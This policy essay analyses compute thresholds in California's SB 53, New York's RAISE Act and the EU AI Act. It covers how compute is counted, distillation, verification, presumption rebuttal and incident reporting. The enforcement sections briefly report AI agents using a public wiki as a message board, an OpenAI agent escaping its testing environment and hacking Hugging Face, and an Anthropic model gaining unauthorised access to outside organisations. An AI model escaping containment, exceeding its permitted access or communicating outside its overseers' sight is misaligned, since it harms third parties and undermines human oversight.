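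New York's RAISE Act originally had guards against both kinds of error. A model had to exceed 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million in compute, the same pair of tests as in the final version of SB 1047. The Act also covered some distilled models. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", and the student can come close to the teacher's abilities for much less compute. The Reason Foundation, in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, gives the minimum cost for these smaller models as $5 million. (It describes the $100 million as a separate way into the category, whereas the Center for Data Innovation correctly calls it a floor.)

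In March 2026 New York removed both provisions and adopted California's language. Illinois's SB 315 and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan proposal in the U.S. House of Representatives, used the same threshold. The AI Diffusion Framework, a federal export policy, had also used 10^26 to identify "controlled models" (Kumar and Manning, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025).

A developer operating in three states benefits from having to determine only once whether it is covered. But New York dropped its cost floor and its coverage of distilled models to achieve this uniformity. Dropping the cost floor makes little difference for now, since a training run of 10^26 operations has normally cost more than $100 million. Dropping distilled models matters sooner, because distillation is a standard way to produce a capable model below the compute threshold.

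### What counts toward the total

The 10^26-operation threshold is nearly as easy to apply as a speed limit when one company trains one model from scratch. It is harder to apply when training involves several rounds or several companies.

When a single company does all the training, SB 53 is fairly clear that the total includes operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The model is below the 10^26 threshold at release. Six months later, an update adds another 2 × 10^25, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26. The updated model is a frontier model, even if users barely notice the difference. The developer can foresee this only by keeping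 a running total for each model.

The threshold is harder to apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that other companies can download a model and train it further. According to Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, the statute seems to require a company that does this to add the original developer's compute to its own. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which relies heavily on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. If Airbnb fine-tuned a sufficiently large Qwen model for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer, even though its business is short-term rentals.

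Curl also considers the opposite reading, under which only a company's own compute counts. Businesses such as Cursor (coding), Harvey (legal work) and Character.AI (chatbots) could then fine-tune powerful open-weight models and release the results with little oversight. This reading therefore risks under-inclusion, whereas the cumulative reading risks over-inclusion, and more careful counting would not tell a company which one applies.

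The statutory wording gives Airbnb a better defence than Curl allows. A person is a *frontier developer* only if the compute "the person has used, or intends to use" for the model reaches the threshold. On the natural reading, the person must use that much itself, and Airbnb's customer-service project would fall far short.

This reading protects Airbnb but leaves a gap. One company might train a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations, and a second might add 3 × 10^25. The finished model would have taken 1.1 × 10^26 operations, making it a frontier model if compute accumulates. But neither company would be a frontier developer, because neither would have used 10^26 operations itself. Since the duties fall on frontier developers, neither company would have any duties for the model.

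Even with a clear rule on accumulation, a company building on Qwen and the state may both be unable to calculate the total compute, because, as Curl points out, Alibaba has not disclosed how much went into Qwen. Distillation adds another problem, since a company could train a large teacher model and sell only students that stayed under the threshold. Curl suggests that officials may need to count the teacher's compute toward the student's total. But if a company used a teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 operations to produce ten small students, all ten would then count as frontier models, including any too weak to worry about.

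As a compromise, Curl proposes counting compute cumulatively but limiting the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. This would cover Google and Microsoft and leave out Airbnb. The result is sensible, but it depends on adding a standard to the rule, because someone would have to decide when an AI business is substantial, and Cursor would be hard to classify.

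### A number that outsiders cannot see

Outsiders cannot readily measure how much compute a developer used to train a model. SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, but the Assembly committee's analysis does not list training compute among the required contents. It lists items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers below the threshold do not have to publish a report, so if a powerful model comes out without one, an outsider cannot tell whether the developer broke the law or was never subject to it.

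Analysts have to estimate training compute, and they have not agreed about which models crossed the threshold. The Center for Data Innovation names xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October of that year that outside analysts put only a few models above 10^26. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

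The effect on one estimate shows how little the analysts had to work with. Vladimir Nesov, who posts calculations of this kind on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations. After the disclosure Nesov revised the guess in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. The old figure assumed 650 billion active parameters (those that take part in processing each token) and 120 training tokens per parameter. The new one assumes 450 billion and 60. Applying the usual formula to each gives

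6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10^26

6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 7.3 × 10^25.

The first model is at three times the legal threshold and the second is well under it. Both sets of assumptions were plausible to a careful outsider working from evidence such as the price of using the model. Estimating from hardware is no more reliable. Chips perform more operations per second on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones, about twice as many on older chips and 4.4 times as many on Nvidia's Rubin generation, according to Nesov. So an analyst who knew which chips a company had used, and for how long, could still be wrong by a factor of four.

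The rule is still meaningful, because the developer knows the total and an investigator could ask for its records. But compute thresholds are usually defended as easy to verify, and that is true only for someone with access to those records. The public, rival companies and customers have to rely on what the developer discloses, if it discloses anything.

### More models above the line

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, projects that roughly 30 notable models will pass the 10^26 threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to the Center for Data Innovation. At that rate, the number would double about every thirteen months. Epoch AI warns that the true totals are probably higher, because models well behind the frontier are less likely to count as notable or to have public documentation. It concludes that a law with a compute threshold would either have to cover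 a large number of models or have its threshold raised over time.

Kaplan's disclosure is a reason for some caution about the projected dates, because projections of this sort start from estimates of the compute used to train existing models. If analysts have overestimated other companies' models as they did Anthropic's, fewer models are above the threshold today, and the 200th will cross it later than projected. The number would still rise as long as computing keeps getting cheaper.

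Maldonado regards the growth as over-inclusion, since lawmakers drew the line to capture a handful of systems. Whether that is right depends on the law's purpose, and SB 53 supports two answers. It instructs the Department of Technology to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If the purpose is to regulate those models, 200 is far too many, because they can't all be at the frontier. But the Act's subject is catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. If the purpose is to reduce that risk, the growth is not by itself over-inclusion, because a model that can contribute to such an incident is no safer when 199 others can too.

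A better reason for letting old models out of the category is that people learn about them. The Institute for Law & AI draws a comparison with the American law on toxic substances, which requires a licence for any "new" chemical, meaning one missing from a list that the environmental regulator maintains. A frontier model could similarly be defined as one whose abilities officials don't yet understand, and it would leave the category as they became familiar with it. The Institute concedes that this definition would be hard to apply, because a regulator would need either a proxy for unfamiliarity or a procedure for sorting models one by one. Under a fixed threshold, a model that crosses 10^26 operations stays covered however well people come to know it.

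Covering harmless models places only a modest burden on developers for now. A developer that exceeds the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold only has to publish a shorter transparency report and report serious incidents. Unnecessary disclosures about a harmless model take little time to write. The burden would grow if legislators also required audits or pre-release approval above the same compute threshold.

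### Capable models below it

The more serious problem is that Kaplan's low-compute models include some that advanced the frontier. The figures are also on the same basis as the statute, since backslashN reports a clarification from Anthropic that the totals include reinforcement learning, which takes place after the original training run. A total that left it out might have fallen below 10^26 for that reason alone.

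Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more capability out of the same number of operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this progress improves efficiency about sixfold a year. Models from different years are hard to compare because AI models soon master most benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The paper therefore uses a statistical model that places models and benchmarks on one scale, which allows comparisons between models that never took the same test.

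If a given level of ability takes 10^26 operations today, then after *t* years at that rate it takes

10^26 ÷ 6^t.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) found slower progress in a much smaller experiment. They trained models using the public methods and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data increased training efficiency by a factor of 12, and better model designs increased it by a factor of 3.7. The combined gain is a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 per year. The table shows how much compute it would take to reproduce a 10^26-operation model at each rate.

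| Years later | Sixfold gain a year | 1.9-fold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.5 × 10^25 |

Both columns depend on the yearly gain being constant and equally large for every kind of ability. The sixfold rate may not hold in other years, and a method that makes a model better at answering school questions may do little or a great deal for its ability to find software vulnerabilities. The table also depends on the developer having access to the best methods, which a small company may lack if the leading laboratories keep theirs secret. The slower rate comes from models trained with at most 10^19 operations, ten million times below the legal threshold. Those models were trained without reinforcement learning and tested on fairly easy questions, so the slower rate is not a reliable forecast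 for frontier models.

The conclusion holds even if the rates are off by a good deal, though. At a sixfold annual gain, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of ten every 15 months. At the slower rate, the same drop takes about three years and eight months. The number that the White House chose in 2023 is already badly out of date if the faster rate is right, and would be before the end of the decade even at the slower one.

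Algorithmic progress is one of several ways to get a powerful model under the line. Maldonado lists several techniques besides distillation for deriving a cheaper model from an existing one, including quantization, which stores the parameters less precisely, and pruning, which removes some of them. Newer "reasoning" models also do much of their computing when they answer a question, by working through intermediate steps, but SB 53 counts only the operations used in training. Two models with the same training total may therefore differ greatly in what they can do for a customer willing to pay for a long answer.

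Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, legal researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, use the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a legal proxy stops serving its purpose. They borrowed it from AI safety research, where a system may score well on the goal its designers wrote down while defeating the goal they intended. The 10^26 threshold is unusual because its two errors require opposite corrections. If legislators want to cover a small number of the largest training runs, Epoch AI's projections imply that they should raise the threshold. If they want to cover every model with the abilities that a 10^26 model had in 2023, the efficiency estimates imply that they should keep lowering it. Either change would worsen the other error, so legislators would have to decide which category they want to cover before choosing a number.

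### Who may change it

The threshold would be easy to redraft, unlike the $20 million testing rule in the earlier example, because its exponent is only two digits long. The important questions are who has the authority to change it and how quickly they can act.

An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power. The Assembly committee lists the removal, along with the exclusion of all foundation models below the compute threshold, among several changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The Act instead requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year whether and how to update the definitions. The Department can only submit a report to the legislature, which can ignore it, although Curl describes the Department as able to update the definition itself.

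The first report is due by 1 January 2027. In preparing it, the Department must consider similar thresholds elsewhere and comments from academics, industry and others. It must also consider how early a developer can know that the law will apply, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These last three are the virtues of a good bright-line rule. Compute does well on the first two, apart from the open-weight cases, and poorly on verification. The Department must also align with any federal definition where that suits the Act's purposes. If Congress enacted 10^26 in the Great American AI Act, California would have a further reason to keep the number, which both would have taken from the same revoked order.

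The Department stopped accepting public comments on 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan published Anthropic's information. It can still consider the disclosure because the Act requires it to assess recent evidence. The question of which companies to cover was still open that autumn. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, includes it among the early design choices facing California.

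Delegating the number to an agency would help, but probably by less than supporters hope. A federal agency normally has to publish a proposed change, take comments, respond to them and then wait at least 30 days before the change takes effect. The Institute for Law & AI estimates that the whole process takes from several months to several years. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls sixfold each year, a threshold meant to track that level would be six times too high after a year of rulemaking. Agencies can skip steps for good cause. The Commerce Department waived the waiting period for an October 2023 rule on exports of AI chips to China. Congress could also write shorter deadlines into an AI statute.

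Congress would also need to be explicit about what it was delegating. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. An agency that merely inferred the power to define "frontier model" from its general duties would therefore be exposed to a lawsuit, but clear authorisation from Congress should protect it. Permission to adjust the quantity of compute might not include the power to replace compute with another measure.

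American export controls on supercomputers ran into that difficulty in the 1990s, when they defined a supercomputer by the number of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines kept overtaking the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Officials were slower to recognise that they needed a different measure. Eventually the existing one stopped distinguishing the machines that mattered, and for several years the controls were, in the Institute's judgement, "ineffective at best".

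### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms but reply that the critics expect too much. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, say that regulators should use a threshold to identify models that might be risky. Crossing it might oblige a developer to notify the government and test the model, and the test results would help determine which precautions were appropriate. Matteo Pistillo and colleagues have also defended compute as an initial filter. This defense does not require a model trained with 1.01 × 10^26 operations to be more dangerous than one trained with 0.99 × 10^26. Regulators would use the threshold only to choose which models to examine first, and it has the practical advantage that they can apply it before a model exists.

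This is a convincing answer to over-inclusion. Doctors use cheap screening tests that wrongly flag many healthy people because a second test can clear them at little cost. But patients whom the first test misses aren't offered the second. A filter can therefore work well when many harmless models fall above the line, but not when more than a very few dangerous ones fall below it. The 2026 disclosure is evidence of the second kind of error. Most of the year's releases from one of the leading developers fell below the threshold, including some that advanced the frontier, so the filter is missing models that its defenders would want officials to examine.

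How serious this is depends on which models the threshold missed. Kaplan's statement concerns most of the Claude models, and Nesov points out that the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 operations. In Nesov's rough calculation, if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and later methods are three times as efficient, a new model would still need about 10^26 to match it. The threshold would then be in roughly the right place for that level of ability. But these figures are guesses about undisclosed numbers, and on the same assumptions another threefold gain in efficiency would reduce the requirement to about 3 × 10^25.

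SB 53 would still cover Anthropic as a company if even one of its models exceeded the threshold. But the safety framework that a large frontier developer must publish applies only to its frontier models, as does the duty to publish a transparency report on release. The Act encourages developers to report serious incidents involving foundation models below the threshold but does not require it. A company could therefore be subject to the Act without having to publish a report on most of the models it sells.

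Heim and Koessler anticipated part of the problem and wanted regulators to update the threshold and combine it with other measures as the technology changed. The states copied the threshold without giving any regulator the power to do either. They also left out most of the second stage. Under the executive order, the threshold served as a filter because developers that crossed it had to report to the government. Under SB 53, crossing it directly triggers the developer's duties. No official examines the model and exempts it if it proves harmless, so the threshold has to be more accurate than a filter would.

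The obvious fix is to lower the threshold, but that is already disputed. In October 2026 the technology investor David Sacks attacked a draft federal bill, which he said Anthropic had written, that would treat models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas reasonable for true frontier companies but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He may well be right about a fixed 10^25 line in the long run, since computing gets cheaper for startups too. The objection is strong if crossing the line brings expensive duties, but weak if it only means filling in a form and running a short test. The lower threshold would also not settle the matter for long, because at a sixfold yearly gain, moving the line from 10^26 to 10^25 makes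 up for about fifteen months of progress.

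## The European Union's 10^25 presumption and the duties behind it

The European Union's AI Act also uses a compute threshold, but crossing it only creates a presumption. The Act's strictest duties for AI models fall on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". (A provider is roughly a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name.) A model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This definition is a standard, because applying it requires comparing models. *Article 51* adds a rule. Once training has taken more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, and the provider has to show that it doesn't.

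Rebuttable presumptions, which are common in law, let a decision-maker infer a fact that is hard to prove from one that is easy to prove. Many courts will presume that somebody who has been missing for seven years is dead, which lets the family settle the estate without a body, but the presumption fails if the person turns out to be alive. The form works well when the easily proved fact is usually a good guide and the affected party holds the evidence that could rebut the inference. The harder a presumption is to rebut, the closer it is to a plain rule, and it becomes one in practice if nobody can rebut it. If every affected party can rebut it, its only effect is to decide who must submit the evidence.

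A provider whose model exceeds the European threshold can still try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models below it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* is therefore right that the threshold is not necessary for classification, but slightly overstates its effect by calling it sufficient. The threshold is also a tenth of the American one. Nesov's revised guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, 7.3 × 10^25 operations, is below the American threshold but about seven times the European one.

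### Counting to 10^25

The Act gives little detail on how to count training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill in much of it. They don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

The 10^25 threshold matters only for general-purpose models. As a first test of whether a model is general-purpose, the guidelines check whether it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that passes this test but can do only a narrow range of tasks does not count as general-purpose. One of the Commission's examples is a model of weather patterns, so the developer of the harmless forecaster in the earlier sections would have no presumption to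 rebut.

Suppose a company plans a general-purpose model called Alder, with 150 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. The usual formula gives 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the 10^25 threshold. But the company produced some of the training text with an older model of 200 billion parameters, which generated 5 trillion tokens at about two operations per parameter per token. The company kept the best fifth. Under the Commission's guidelines, it should count the computation behind all 5 trillion tokens, including those it discarded, unless the text is publicly accessible. This adds 2 × 10^24 operations and brings Alder's total to 1.1 × 10^25. If only the text it kept counted, the total would be 9.4 × 10^24, below the threshold.

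As a general principle, providers should include all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. They may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning. They may also leave out the training of a teacher model used in distillation. Curl wanted California's officials to consider counting the teacher's compute, but the Commission has decided against counting it. A company might still find it hard to escape the rules by shrinking its own large model, because the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large training run as the same model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) takes the guidelines to mean that smaller, more efficient variants still count as general-purpose models if the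 larger ones did. A company that distils another company's model can exclude all the compute used to train that model.

Estimates only need to be accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 operations in good faith may therefore have used up to 1.17 × 10^25, so the threshold is less precise than it looks. Under the guidelines, providers near the threshold should keep monitoring their compute use during and after training, which reduces the problem. The guidelines also count an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 16-bit numbers, which settles one of the difficulties that outside analysts face with chips.

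### One model above the line and one below

Alder's developer should estimate the total before the main training run starts. If it settles on its plan on 1 March, *Article 52* in the European Commission's text requires it to notify the Commission by 15 March at the latest. It must report the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. With the notification, it may submit arguments that Alder "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk.

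The developer bears the burden of proof and has to supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them. The Commission advises it to add details such as Alder's architecture and training methods. The Commission then assesses whether these arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. It also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, which would help Alder because it is only 10% over. A promise to add safeguards would not help, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to reduce.

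Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, and the duties apply while the developer waits. If the Commission intends to reject the developer's arguments, it must first send the developer a draft decision and give it a chance to respond. If the Commission accepts them, Alder stops being classified as a model with systemic risk on the day the developer learns of the decision. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

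A threshold that gives early warning makes the timing awkward for a developer with a good case. Article 52 allows these arguments only "with its notification", and in March Alder has not yet been trained. The developer has two weeks to show, from forecasts, that Alder will fall short of the most advanced models.

A hypothetical rival model, Birch, took 6 × 10^24 operations to train, so the presumption does not apply. But its developer used better methods, and Birch matches the leading models on most benchmarks. High-impact capabilities are enough on their own to classify a model as posing systemic risk. Under the guidelines, a provider must comply from the moment its model has those capabilities, but only the compute tests trigger the duty to notify unless the Commission adopts further criteria. Birch's developer may therefore owe all the duties for systemic-risk models without having to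 tell anyone that it does. It would first have to conclude that its own model is among the most advanced in the world, and it has a financial reason not to reach that conclusion.

The Commission can resolve this by designating Birch, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. The Commission must consider seven criteria in an annex to the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* lists technical inputs first (parameters, data and compute), then the types of input and output, benchmark results, and how widely people use the model. The annex also presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. These criteria cover dangers that compute misses. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model below the line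 might pose systemic risk through its reach or through "scaffolding", software that gives a model tools and lets it carry out long tasks.

For Birch, the burden falls on the Commission instead, which has to find the model, gather the evidence and justify its conclusion. The Commission has no deadline for doing this, and a designation on these criteria takes effect only when it notifies the developer. The developer may ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months after the designation, and needs objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since that decision. If the Commission refuses, the developer can ask again six months later.

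Oddly, Birch may be able to shed its duties more easily than Alder. Newer models will surpass a designated model, and its developer can cite that as a new reason to lift the designation. Article 52 has no equivalent procedure for a model that was state of the art when its provider notified the Commission and is ordinary three years later.

### Companies that modify a model

The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes responsible for the result. Under the guidelines, the company becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as went into the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this will happen only in exceptional circumstances.

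This closes the gap in SB 53 from the previous section, where one company trained a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations, another added 3 × 10^25, and neither had any duties. In Europe, the original developer is well over 10^25 and the second company has used 37.5% of the original compute, so both are providers of a model with systemic risk. Airbnb would also get a clearer answer than in California. If it can neither learn nor estimate how much compute went into a Qwen model, its threshold is a third of 10^25 operations if the model is in the systemic-risk class, and a third of 10^23 otherwise. Fine-tuning a customer-service assistant should stay far below the higher threshold. If it exceeded the lower one, Airbnb would mainly have to document its own changes.

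The fraction has strange results for very large models. A company could spend 2 × 10^25 operations modifying a model that took 3 × 10^26 to train, and it would not become a provider, although a new model trained with that much compute would be presumed to pose systemic risk. The company's allowance is 10^26 if it knows the original total, but only about 3.3 × 10^24, thirty times less, if it doesn't know the total and can't estimate it. The Commission justifies a relative threshold by saying that the same amount of extra training data takes more compute in a larger model. That is true, but the dangerous changes aren't necessarily the ones that take the most data. Teaching a model to stop refusing requests for help with weapons, for example, might take very little data.

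### From "without undue delay" to an incident report

The duties that the presumption triggers are mostly standards, and their wording gives engineers little specific guidance. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models with methods "reflecting the state of the art", to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to report serious incidents "without undue delay" and to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity.

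The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025 after consulting developers and others, makes these duties more specific. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to write a framework for managing systemic risk and to assess each model before release. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the Code narrows systemic risk to four kinds: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Much of the chapter still relies on judgement, because each developer decides in its own framework how much risk is acceptable and has to justify that decision.

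On incident reporting, the Code comes much closer to a rule. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign approaches, notes that the Code's deadlines vary with severity. A signatory must send its initial report within a set time of learning that its model was involved.

| What the incident led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
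| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

An incident involving OpenAI, which signed the Code in 2025, tested this part of it in September 2026. On 5 September the company confirmed that its AI agents had been using DseWiki, a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz, as a message board. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed two days later that it had received an incident report from OpenAI. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier refused to say when the report had arrived. The date matters because, according to The Next Web, OpenAI's leaders had known about the episode for weeks before the company confirmed it.

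Several weeks would exceed every deadline in the table. But the table applies only to serious incidents, and it isn't clear that this was one. The guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", which fits theft of the model's parameters better than a model's misuse of a third party's website. The Code has replaced "undue delay" with a number of days, but whether those deadlines apply still depends on how "serious" is interpreted. The content of a report needs judgement too. Regnier said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned. Since the Act's confidentiality rules cover such reports, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's report was precise.

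Signing the Code gives a company limited legal protection. It is a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission promises to focus on whether signatories follow the Code. The Commission may also reduce the fine of a company that has kept its commitments. But a company will be presumed to have obeyed the Act only if it complies with harmonised standards, the formal technical standards that the Code is meant to stand in for until they are ready. A provider that refuses to sign can comply in other ways, but the Commission expects it to explain how, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's. The Commission also warns that such a provider may receive more requests for information. The guidelines don't apply to liability law, so they give a signatory no defence against a suit for damages.

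This arrangement is close to what Schuett and colleagues recommend, which is to start with principles and move to rules. It gives most companies a practical reason to follow the Code. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the European Commission, says that most of the relevant providers have signed it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

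The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, says that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. According to Cornelißen, more than 30 companies received requests, and most of them were not already in informal contact with the Office. In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic as well. These concerned two incidents from the summer, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites a Euronews report. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. By late November the Commission had asked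 both companies for more information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, says it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, which could include an agent in a testing environment. However, Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development, and the Commission considers a model regulated from its main training run onward. No court has ruled on the Commission's reading, but it makes better sense of the duties, since a provider can hardly manage the risk of a model escaping from tests if the law doesn't apply until release.

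Nobody seems to have rebutted the presumption publicly by early December 2026, and no designation of a model below the line has come to light. Some arguments may have taken place in private. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, but the Commission can withhold trade secrets.

### Whether the presumption reduces both errors

In theory, the Act can correct both kinds of error. A provider can rebut the presumption for a harmless model above the threshold, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it. But both remedies cost money, and a different party pays for each.

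A provider will contest the presumption only if the expected saving exceeds the cost of arguing. Suppose that the Article 55 duties would cost $2 million over a model's life, and that a quarter of this falls due before the Commission answers. A successful challenge would then save $1.5 million, so with a 30% chance of success the attempt is worth $450,000. A provider that would have to spend $500,000 on tests and lawyers will therefore comply, even if its model is harmless. A large company that already has a safety framework for its other models would save less. A smaller company with a single unremarkable model just over the threshold has the most to gain, but it may also be the least able to afford the lawyers. Pride and marketing also discourage challenges, because a company would have to tell the Commission that a model it advertises as state of the art is not.

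The Act's drafters expected rebuttals to be exceptional, but that expectation will be hard to sustain. Kumar and Manning projected in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and not all of these can match the most advanced models. The Commission will either have to accept rebuttals routinely, so that the presumption mostly creates paperwork, or keep many ordinary models in a class meant for the most advanced ones.

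Correcting under-inclusion is harder because nobody outside the Commission has a comparable reason to start the process. Birch's developer would rather stay unnoticed. If it publishes Birch under a free and open-source licence, it does not have to keep technical documentation for the AI Office unless Birch is in the systemic-risk class, and the Office would need that documentation to find out whether it is. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil-society organisations and others complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check them, including their compute figures.

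That capacity is small. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Thirty-six people can probably examine a few contested classifications a year alongside their other work, but they can't also watch every model below 10^25 for signs that it has caught up with the leading models. The presumption is therefore likely to reduce over-inclusion more than under-inclusion, at least for providers that can afford to contest their classification. It still improves on the American threshold, which has no procedure for correcting either error.

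Changing the number would reduce the need for argument. The Commission can change it by delegated act, a regulation that the EU's legislators authorise it to make on specified points. The European Parliament and the member governments then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Article 51 says the Commission "shall" use this power when necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, and mentions improvements in algorithms and hardware as possible reasons. The Commission had not changed the number by 27 July 2026, when its official text of Article 51 still read 10^25.

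The Act specifies what the compute threshold should track, which SB 53 leaves unclear. It defines high-impact capabilities relative to the best models of the day, and the Commission expects the level to change over time. The threshold should therefore follow the compute that the leading models use, whether that rises or falls. But under a relative test, a model can drop out of the class without becoming any safer.

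The Commission may also supplement compute with benchmarks and other indicators. In an earlier question-and-answer document, it said that its in-house scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, was studying how to classify models with systemic risk. The 2025 guidelines drew on a pool of experts that the Centre had assembled. Benchmarks would measure high-impact capabilities more directly than compute does. But a developer can't run them until it has a model to test, and its two weeks to notify the Commission under Article 52 may end before training begins.

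## Proposals to replace training compute with revenue, measured capability or training loss

Training compute gives officials an earlier warning than benchmarks but is a worse guide to danger. Other measures that could determine which models a law covers involve similar compromises. Four questions help compare them: whether a developer can tell before training that a model will be covered, whether outsiders can check the measurement, how a developer might manipulate it, and how closely it tracks the danger.

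| Measure | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | How to manipulate it | Link to the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company revenue or research spending | Yes | Auditors can | Relabel spending or split the company | Weak, since it describes the company |
| Compute relative to the largest model | Only if a regulator publishes the line | Only with the developer's records | Train just below the line | As weak as any compute figure |
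| Number of users | No | Partly | Count users narrowly | Shows reach only |
| Measured capability | No | Yes, with access to the model | Test half-heartedly | Strongest |
| Training loss | Only as a forecast | Only with access to the unfinished model | Make the model worse at predicting text | Misses later training |

### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers, regardless of the properties of their individual models. The law might cover a company once its yearly spending on AI research and development, or on computing, passed a set amount. American law already regulates insurance and financial services firms in this way, because risky products in those industries change quickly.

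Their main evidence against model-based triggers is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which works through a problem before answering. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a far smaller version that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and from using more computation while answering. Other leading companies soon copied the method. A trigger based on spending would have covered these models even though the drafters had not foreseen the technique.

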